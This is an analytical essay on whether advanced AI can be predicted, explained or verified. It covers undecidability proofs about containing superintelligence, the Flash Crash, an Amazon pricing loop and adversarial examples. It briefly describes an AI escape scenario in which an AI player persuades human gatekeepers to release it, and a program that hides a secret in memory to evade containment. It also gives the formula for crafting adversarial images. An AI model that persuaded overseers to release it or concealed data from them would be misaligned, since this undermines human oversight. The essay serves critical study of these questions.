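A standard measure of surprise makes the contrast exact. If someone gave an event the probability $p$ and it happens, the surprise in bits is

$$-\log_2 p$$

A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit of surprise. A chess move to which a spectator gave a probability of 0.01 carries 6.64 bits, while a win to which the spectator gave 0.99 carries only 0.0145 bits. The surprise of successive moves adds up. If the spectator gives a probability of 0.2 to each of a strong program's forty moves and 0.99 to its victory, the moves together carry about 93 bits, but the victory still carries only 0.0145.

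The spectator can predict the winner without predicting the moves that determine the result, because a huge number of different games end in a win for the stronger player. Arbital shows what the spectator knows beyond the odds of each move by imagining a player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities he would give to Deep Blue's moves. His forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he concludes that he missed something, though he would consider the same move by RandomBlue a blunder.

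The most famous case of this kind came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experienced players would hardly ever play at that stage, and some commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained on human games, estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

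Before the match, though, Lee and many other professionals had expected Lee to win. The result was easy to predict only for people who already knew how strong AlphaGo was, and even they would have been wrong about the fourth game, which Lee won. The chess program Stockfish 17, by contrast, has a long record of beating everyone. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it as an example. A person who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The page makes a similar prediction about AIs that act in the real world, which it says will become harder to predict in detail but more certain to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

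Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer this as reassurance, since the destination may be one that nobody wants. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay compared Kasparov and the driver with a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict because the thermostat corrects every departure from 20°C. The comparison explains most of what seems puzzling in the airport example, and it shows that predicting the outcome depends on knowing the setting or the destination.

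In an entry for Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody knows the goal of a trained network. If a system's goal is a summary of what it tends to do, people have to predict its behaviour before they can state its goal. If the network picked up its goal in training, that goal may differ from the one its makers had in mind. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. Once outside with a pot of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to value red floor. If engineers had wired the goal in directly, they would know what it was, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a fantasy for the systems now in use.

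People know a chess program's goal because winning at chess has an exact definition and the program does nothing else, and they know the goal of a friend who is driving from long experience of friends. With a new kind of AI system, a forecaster has neither an exact definition of the goal nor long experience to go on. Greater ability therefore makes it more certain that the system will achieve its goal, but doesn't help the forecaster work out what that goal is.

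### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offered a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to chess. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. This is correct, but a reader of the page pointed out that a person could also find the moves by working through Deep Blue's whole calculation on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position a minute, a person would need about 68,000 years to find a single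 move. The proof therefore needs to rule out both unlimited time and help from machines, since anyone with a second Deep Blue could get the answer in three minutes.

It is also doubtful that a person who can make the same decisions as a system is as smart as the system. A pupil with a stolen answer sheet can give the same answers as the examiner without understanding any of them. A receptionist who has watched a doctor for ten years may be able to predict nearly every prescription, but would not know what to prescribe for an unfamiliar condition. Yampolskiy could reply that "as smart" means only "able to produce the same decisions", by whatever method, but then the proof reduces to the tautology that people who cannot produce a system's decisions cannot produce them.

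The word "smarter" is also a problem because it treats intelligence as a single scale. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. Chess has many exceptions. Any club player can predict a grandmaster's next move when the grandmaster's queen has just been taken and there is one obvious way to recapture, but nobody can predict what a six-year-old will do. Yampolskiy also quotes Arbital's remark that a program could be less competent than people overall and still baffle them, because it looks for solutions in places where they have trouble looking.

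The proof's greatest weakness is the phrase "precisely and consistently" in Yampolskiy's definition. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that someone can predict every decision exactly, so it shows only that they will get at least one wrong. A forecaster who was right about 999 of every thousand decisions would be consistent with the theorem and extremely useful. The title of Yampolskiy's journal version more carefully limits the claim to the impossibility of accurately predicting *all* actions of a smarter agent.

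Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" permanently impossible, although people can still make AI safer. This doesn't follow from the proof. Nobody can predict Stockfish's next move, but it is sure to be legal because the program chooses only among legal moves. If people could list safe actions and build a system that could take no others, they wouldn't need to know which one it would take. There may be good reasons to think they can't write such a list for a system that acts in the open world, but the proof doesn't provide them.

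### Explanations that nobody could follow

Yampolskiy's companion paper on explanation has the same strengths and weaknesses. It describes a real difficulty with the example of the mortgage lender, whose explanations are either complete and useless or short and inaccurate. Yampolskiy also accepts that systems range from those that are easy to explain in full, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, to those nobody could explain.

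Several of the further arguments don't fully support their conclusions. One is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so there must be minds with more states than any human could take in. That is true, but people rarely understand something by holding all its states in their heads. A circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, far more than anyone could look at, but a first-year engineering student can understand it because it repeats one simple step 64 times. Whether people can understand a trained network depends on whether it has this kind of structure, and counting its states doesn't show whether it does.

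Yampolskiy also argues that no person could grasp a concept that required an IQ of 250, because no one has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against each other and doesn't measure how hard a concept is. On the usual scale, about one person in $10^{23}$ would score 250, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

The most ambitious argument relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. It shows that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a computer could list them, some true statements about numbers can't be proved from those axioms. Yampolskiy matches each decision of an AI to a mathematical conjecture and each explanation to a proof. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about, and his argument fails for that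 reason. If the bank's network refuses an applicant, "this network, given this application, outputs a refusal" is a statement about a finite calculation, and writing out the calculation proves it. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to statements like that. It might apply to the claim that the refusal was the best possible decision, but people hardly ever have such a proof for their own decisions either.

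The paper ends by claiming that no nontrivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. Its own chess program, which justifies a queen sacrifice by showing the forced checkmate, is a counterexample.

### Why no program can check every program

Another group of arguments starts from a theorem about computers. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it can be hard to tell which a program will do, even if it is very short. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is false.

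The halting problem is to find one method that always correctly determines whether a given program will stop on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no such method exists. If a program called Checker could do this, someone could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses Checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the prediction is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts. This contradicts the assumption that Checker is always correct, so Checker cannot exist.

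In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost anything one might want to know about a program's results. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which can be applied to the question of whether a lending program would ever refuse anyone. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one can write a lending program that runs $T$ on $I$, ignores the result, and then refuses every applicant. This program refuses everyone if $T$ stops, but never refuses anyone if $T$ runs forever. So a method that could tell, for every lending program, whether it would ever refuse anyone could also tell whether $T$ stops, and no method can do that for every $T$. The same argument works for any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

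Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this to AI safety in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021 and got a good deal of press attention. They assume the best case, in which people have defined harm precisely and want a program that decides whether another program will cause it. They then construct a program that runs any given program $T$ on an input $I$, in isolation so that this step is harmless, and afterwards does something harmful. It causes harm if and only if $T$ stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so none exists. They argue that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can guarantee to contain one.

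The mathematics is correct, but it only rules out a single checker that works on every possible program, which nobody needs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with calculators. Someone could write a calculator program that starts giving wrong answers if some other program $T$ stops. So no general method can decide whether a program is a reliable calculator, yet companies have sold reliable calculators for decades by writing programs whose behaviour doesn't depend on whether some arbitrary $T$ stops. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an earlier reply, from 2021, in which Jaime Sevilla and John Burden pointed out that the theorem would not apply to AI systems built with the same restriction.

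A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know". It then approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones. Turing's and Rice's results don't rule this out, and engineers do it routinely for the software that controls trains. Alfonseca and colleagues mention this kind of verification but think it is useless for a superintelligence, because it works only on narrow classes of programs, and a system that helps with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the whole world as input.

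Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated their argument with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No general method can identify busy beavers. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that even among machines with five internal states, about 40 remained unsettled, and asked how anyone could hope to check a superintelligence if people could not deal with these. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled all of them with a computer-checked formal proof, which weakens the example. The longest-running five-state machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps, as people had suspected since 1989. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people settled some 17 trillion machines by working through cases, most of them in large batches.

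The bank's neural network does a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops, so the halting problem does not arise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several facts about a set of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons. They proved, for example, that one of the networks will always report no conflict when another aircraft is far enough away. They did this without being able to explain the network or predict all its outputs. The method gets very slow as networks grow, and today's language models are many millions of times larger. The proof also required a numerical definition of "far enough away", and nobody knows how to write one for "harms people". Alfonseca and colleagues assumed at the start that this problem was solved, although in practice it may be the bigger obstacle.

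A chatbot that can write notes to itself and read them back is less limited than the bank's network. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans that a language model with an external memory can carry out any computation. They think this puts the burden on engineers to show that they can build highly intelligent systems without that ability. I would make that claim less strongly, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also carry out any computation, and only the programs it actually runs matter.

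### Properties that Rice's theorem does not cover

Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, since "displays superintelligence" is a property that some programs have and others lack. Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that Rice's theorem covers only a program's results, not how the program gets them. He asks the reader to imagine a ChatGPT that gave the same answers as the real one but took a year to answer each question. People would probably think it less intelligent. If speed is part of intelligence, two programs with identical results can differ in intelligence, and the theorem doesn't apply.

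Fox makes a similar point about containment, using the example of a program that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then gives an innocent answer. Anyone watching the memory could steal the secret, so the program isn't contained, even though its output matches that of a contained program. Fox concludes that it is still an open question whether a general method could recognise contained machines.

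This is a gap in the proof, but it gives little reassurance. Fox suspects that no such method exists, partly because people can be persuaded. In five informal experiments in the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, using only text chat, and succeeded three times. Fox also accepts that if harm depends only on a program's output, as Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, their conclusion about harm stands. The objection is stronger against the claim about recognising superintelligence.

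### Could a system predict itself?

The halting problem does not rule out a checker for one particular system, so Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wanted an argument that would. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation, the process of weighing reasons before deciding, will end before it has deliberated. If an algorithm could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system would do harm, the system could run the algorithm on itself and learn how its deliberation about harmful actions would end without deliberating. That would contradict their claim, so they conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

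They admit they have no proof of the claim about deliberation, and ask readers to find it plausible. The claim has some appeal, because if a woman could find out in advance which job offer she will accept after a week's thought, it is hard to see what the week would be for. They add that this is compatible with her brain following fixed laws. Somebody with a perfect scanner might predict her choice, but she would take far longer to work it out from her brain cells than to make up her mind.

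But a safety algorithm only has to establish that the outcome of the deliberation will fall within certain limits. Suppose the bank's system can assess an application in any way, but separate code blocks every loan above 50,000. The system can predict before it deliberates that it will not lend 60,000, even though the rest of the decision is still open. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that this limit lies outside the deliberation, and that they doubt anyone could put every kind of harm behind such a barrier. They may be right, but that doubt is about engineering rather than a paradox of self-knowledge.

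The argument also requires that the system be able to use the algorithm. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend this by assuming that an intelligent system can use any procedure sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety algorithm has to be simpler than the system it checks. They acknowledge that both assumptions are open to question. Designers might keep the system from seeing its own code, which it would need to run the check, though Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody knows how to do this with a system that learns flexibly. The algorithm might also be larger and slower than the system but not very intelligent. They call this pure speculation, but the proof about the drone networks is a small-scale example, since checking a network took far more computing than running it.

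Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's biggest concession is that their argument covers only prediction with certainty, so it does not apply to probabilistic safety checks. If "with certainty" is changed to "with high probability", the claim about deliberation becomes false and the argument fails. People routinely predict their own decisions with high probability, and can be fairly sure, without giving it any thought, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

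They try to close this gap with the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 and which people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". On their reading, a controller has to match the structure of the system it controls, so anything able to control a dangerous AI would be about as complicated as the AI, and just as dangerous. But the theorem shows only, roughly, that the simplest of the best possible regulators will respond in the same way whenever the system is in the same state. The regulator may still treat many different states alike. For example, a thermostat with two states, on and off, can control the temperature of a room containing trillions of trillions of air molecules.

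### Predicting the large scale without the small

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Yampolskiy cites this to support his argument that AI is unpredictable, but he also quotes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some of these processes become predictable when one ignores the details.

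Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that can each be black or white. At every step each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of these rules are so rich that they can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to them, and no general method can say what they will eventually do. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of $N$ and replaced each block with a single large cell. They then looked for a new rule for the large cells that would stay in step with the old one:

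$$P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original row, $f^N$ means applying the old rule $N$ times, $P$ turns blocks into large cells, and $g$ is the new rule. By this equation, running the detailed system and then turning its blocks into large cells gives the same result as making the large cells first and then running the simpler system.

This works, for example, with a simple rule in which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. The cells can be grouped in pairs, with a pair counted as black if both its cells are. After two steps, a pair is black only if it and the pairs on either side were black at the start. The pairs therefore follow the same rule as the cells, with half as many units to track and half as many steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld found groupings for much more complicated rules, including some that can carry out any computation. In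 those cases the groups could be predictable even though the individual cells were not.

This is a good reply to the claim that irreducible processes are unpredictable at every level, but it does not show that any given system has a useful coarse description. The blurring may remove the details people care about. A bank might forecast its total losses very accurately without knowing that its network has stopped lending to one part of town. Nobody has found an equation like Israeli and Goldenfeld's for a large language model, and researchers have had to find out by measuring whether they can forecast such models at any level of detail.

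### What the proofs mean for safety

If Turing and Rice are right, no program can certify every AI system anyone might submit, even if the program is itself a superintelligence. Governments therefore cannot require such a program, and companies cannot honestly sell one. Safety then has to come from how people design a particular system, or from evidence about how it behaves.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue for building AI systems to be aligned by design. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some chosen standard. But they show that infinitely many aligned systems can be built from a finite set of operations that have been proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to halt after a finite number of steps. The approach depends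 on the parts staying safe when combined, which Perrow's work on nuclear power stations suggests can't be taken for granted. It also means giving up the method that produced today's most capable models, in which developers train a network first and find out what it does afterwards.

Alfonseca and colleagues remark that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches a nuclear missile, yet people open apps all day without worrying. The researchers think it is unclear whether this confidence can extend to a superintelligence. I think they are right to be unsure, but their theorem cannot be the reason, because it applies to a phone app as much as to a superintelligence. If AI is more dangerous than a phone, the reason must lie in things the theorem leaves out, such as how capable the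 system is, what goals it has learned, and how much people have handed over to it.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that anyone who wants to build a system smarter than people should have to show that it is safe. If nobody can, they say, governments should concentrate on preventing such systems, much as they have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. They don't think their argument is strong enough to justify abandoning alignment research. Their case for putting the burden of proof on developers doesn't need the self-prediction argument, because it would be just as strong if a proof of safety were possible and developers hadn't produced one.

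Yampolskiy's most practical warning is that if people get used to accepting an AI's answers without any explanation, they will not be able to tell when it starts giving wrong or manipulative ones. The warning does not depend on a theorem about superintelligence, and the problem can arise with a system much less intelligent than the people who use it.

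## Markets and neural networks that worked without being understood, 2010 to 2021

By 2010, traders on the American stock market routinely let programs act without asking for reasons. In 2009, about 61 percent of share trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. As far as anyone knows, the people who wrote these programs understood them. On 6 May 2010, the programs took part in a crash that lasted only minutes, and people still argue about its cause.

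### The Flash Crash

May 6, 2010 began badly for the markets because investors feared that Greece would fail to pay its debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 2.5 percent. Staff at two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent nearly five months reconstructing what happened next and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

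The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had already shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes. A similar sale by the same company, which took price and time into account, had needed more than five hours for its first 75,000 contracts.

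The rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. To use invented numbers, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the traders who bought them then trade them among themselves and the volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, until they held about 3,300 more than they had sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The price fell by about 3 percent in those four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they quickly resold contracts to each other, trading more than 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent, and standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

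At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some buyers came back, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed, even though Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares, because traders who bought cheap E-Minis were selling the matching shares at the same time. When prices moved too far, many firms' programs paused, as designed, so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff wondered whether their data were wrong, others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, and many firms withdrew. Sell orders then met the only bids left, including one-cent placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, for example, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich,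 Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

At its lowest point the Dow was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and shares had briefly lost around $1 trillion in value. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators blamed a very large automated sale in a market already short of buyers. Many people criticised this explanation, including the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (Fortune, 2016). The exchange pointed out that Waddell & Reed had made less than 5 percent of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and had done more than half of its selling while the market was rising. The regulators' figures are consistent with the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts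 by 2:45.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would think the price was about to fall. This practice is known as spoofing. According to the US Department of Justice, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The plea established what he had done over several years, but not whether it had caused the crash.

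Aldrich and colleagues doubted that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They studied every order in the E-Mini market, millisecond by millisecond, and found that large volumes of orders far from the current price, like Sarao's, had almost no effect on later prices. They thought the regulators' account fitted the data better. But they noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were arriving later and later as the crash went on. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The delays may have frightened traders away, or they may have been a result of the rush of trading. To find out, researchers would need to know which data the trading programs used and what made them withdraw, and that information is not public.

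*The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, provides the most useful evidence about the programs. It uses records of each account's E-Mini trades for 6 May and the three days before. The high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the earlier days, but the slower firms classed as market makers did not. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8 percent of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell. Their usual trading was harmless on an ordinary day but could not absorb a sale of that size.

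In a third paper with the same main title, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets also broke down. This evidence is only suggestive, but it too concerns the connections between traders rather than a faulty program.

The lawyer Matt Scherer (2017) wrote in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, that as far as he knew, nobody had suggested that the designers of the algorithms didn't understand them. But nobody, he wrote, could model or predict how the algorithms would interact. He thought the risks from these interactions were easier to manage than the risks of a technology that is itself poorly understood.

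The five-second pause gives that view some support, because it worked even though no one knew the cause of the fall. Regulators soon introduced similar pauses for individual shares. But on 24 August 2015, a later version of these safeguards halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what funds holding the halted shares were worth. Perrow's warning that safety devices can interact with the rest of a system applied here too.

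### A price war over a book about flies

The Flash Crash involved thousands of traders and millions of orders. A much smaller case the following year involved only two sellers, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

In April 2011 Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found a genetics textbook, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, on sale at Amazon for over a million dollars. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

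Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April and worked out the sellers' rules, which January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) reports. A seller by the name of profnath kept setting its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Bordeebook then set its own at 1.27059 times profnath's. If bordeebook's price is $p_n$ after $n$ rounds, then

$$p_{n+1} = 1.27059 \times 0.9983 \times p_n \approx 1.268\,p_n$$

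Each round therefore raised the price by about 26.8 percent, so three rounds slightly more than doubled it. Ten rounds multiply the price by 10.78, which takes $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million. That matches the peak of $23,698,655.93, which The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) dates to 18 April, when profnath noticed and stepped in. A new copy that started at $40 would have reached the price Eisen first saw in only about 46 rounds.

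Eisen guessed that profnath had the book and wanted to sell it for slightly less than anyone else. Bordeebook probably did not have it, and was charging enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit if an order came in. Both rules were reasonable. If bordeebook had added less than about 0.17 percent to profnath's price, the same loop would have slowly lowered prices. Each seller chose only one of the two multipliers, but whether prices rose or fell depended on their product.

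Researchers often use the word "emergent" for behaviour like this. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour more strictly, as behaviour of a whole system that people cannot deduce from the behaviour of its individual components. The book prices do not quite meet that definition, because anyone who knew both rules could have predicted them. The sellers did not know both rules, though either program could easily have included a maximum price. Darius and colleagues worry about harder cases, such as AI agents that trade electricity and all start to copy one another, or learn to keep prices high without any agreement. These cases are hypothetical, and the paper describes research on the subject as only just beginning.

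### Cats, guacamole and rifles

When a component is a neural network, people may not understand the component itself. After 2012, neural networks became the best programs for recognising objects in photographs, and researchers soon found that tiny changes to a picture could make a network fail completely. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

The method for making one is close to the method for training a network. In training, a program keeps the picture fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. To make a network see a cat as guacamole, the attacker calculates, for each number $x$ in the picture, whether a small increase would raise or lower the guacamole score $G$, and then moves it a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

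$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x}\right)$$

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google explained in 2014 why such small changes have such large effects. Google's Inception network takes in a picture as 268,203 numbers. Suppose for simplicity that each number is between 0 and 1, and that the guacamole score is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would add about 27 to it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.05. The network can therefore classify grainy photographs well and still misclassify a picture with no visible flaws.

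In 2017 a group of MIT students including Anish Athalye made a picture of a cat that the neural network Inception classified as guacamole with near certainty. They also fooled the network with a physical object, a printed plastic turtle. They calculated a pattern for its shell that would work on average across many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. The object still looked like a turtle to people, but in 100 photographs the network classified it as a rifle 82 times and as a turtle only twice.

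An experiment that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT published in 2019 suggests that the networks had learned something real about cats and turtles. The researchers altered thousands of pictures so that a network would misclassify them, and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone. Every label looked like a mistake to a person, but the new network classified up to 63 percent of ordinary photographs in ten categories correctly, against 10 percent for guessing. The altered pictures must have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs and that people can't see.

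This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a network only by its results. Two networks can do equally well on a test even if one relies on ears and whiskers and the other on faint textures that an attacker can add to anything. Researchers have made networks more resistant by training them on adversarial examples, usually with some loss of accuracy on normal pictures. The danger also depends on somebody having a reason to attack, but such reasons are easy to find. In medicine, for instance, researchers have altered images of skin lesions to change a network's diagnosis, and a dishonest clinic might do the same to claim money from an insurer.

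### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, calls the general condition "intellectual debt". In *Intellectual Debt*, a chapter that grew out of essays from 2019, Zittrain (2022) explains that people take on this debt when they use an answer before they know why it works. As with a loan, they benefit immediately, and they may find out why the answer works soon, much later or never.

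Zittrain's opening examples come from medicine. Chemists made aspirin in 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, although the British pharmacologist John Vane had worked out the main part by 1971. Even by the earlier date, people took aspirin for more than 70 years without an explanation. The official leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Drug companies often find their products by trying many substances on mice and keeping those that help. Zittrain thinks machine learning produces answers in much the same way and is now spreading the practice to nearly every other field.

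He gives three reasons to worry. First, people who don't know how a system works cannot easily tell how it will handle unusual cases, and the cat and the turtle show that it can handle them very badly. Second, attackers can produce cases that would never turn up by chance. Third, years of correct answers don't rule out a failure, and may lead a company to get rid of the people who used to check the answers.

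Zittrain's next reason is that these systems will not stay separate. One network's output becomes another's input and, as with the book about flies, even two very simple programs can produce absurd results together. He compares this with technical debt, the software engineers' term for the problems that hasty fixes like those Weizenbaum complained about cause later. In 2012, a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland went wrong, and millions of customers could not withdraw or transfer their money. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. Technical debt usually has an owner, and the bank knew that the repair was its job, but intellectual debt can build up between systems that belong to different people, where nobody is responsible for it.

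Zittrain's last worry is that fewer scientists will look for theories if public funders follow the lead of companies, which hold much of the data and may be satisfied with predictions that have no theory behind them. He considers this the most profound of his three worries, but it has the least evidence, because a good prediction can start a search for an explanation as easily as end it. In his own example, scientists eventually explained how aspirin works, and the explanation gave them leads for making better painkillers.

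Zittrain would let people keep using answers they can't explain, but he proposes a kind of balance sheet that records where society relies on them. He would also have companies deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them. Nobody needs a theory of why peanut butter and banana go well on a pizza, but an unexplained system that decides on medical treatment should be near the top of the list.

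### The reply from medicine

The comparison with drugs also works against Zittrain. If doctors can responsibly prescribe a medicine whose mechanism nobody knows, a bank or a hospital should be able to use a network on the same terms. Scherer made this argument in 2017, citing Edward Jenner, who began vaccinating people against smallpox in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. He wrote that society decided long ago not to ban drugs just because nobody knows how they work, and instead requires companies to test them thoroughly before selling them.

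Vijay Pande, an investor and former Stanford chemist, argued in a *New York Times* article of January 2018 that human intelligence has always been a black box too. A doctor can list some of the facts behind a diagnosis, but can't say exactly how years of training and thousands of earlier patients combined to produce it.

The philosopher Alex London, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a system is accurate and reliable for a particular purpose, and whether someone has tested this properly, than about whether anyone can explain it. He pointed out that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so demanding an explanation may give people false confidence.

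A trial of heart drugs supports London's argument. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The explanation was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the heartbeats. But when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Without the trial, doctors who trusted the explanation would have kept prescribing drugs that increased deaths.

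The argument is convincing for a product that stays the same and has measurable effects. A tablet of modafinil contains the same molecule every year, whereas a company may replace its model every few months, and few companies have put a model through anything like a drug trial. Most tests use old records, which can be badly misleading. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which produced readable rules from the same records, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthmatics in the records had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the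 same thing and decided not to use it on patients.

Because the rule was readable, people found the mistake before anyone was hurt. A proper trial would also have exposed it, but perhaps only after some asthmatics had died.

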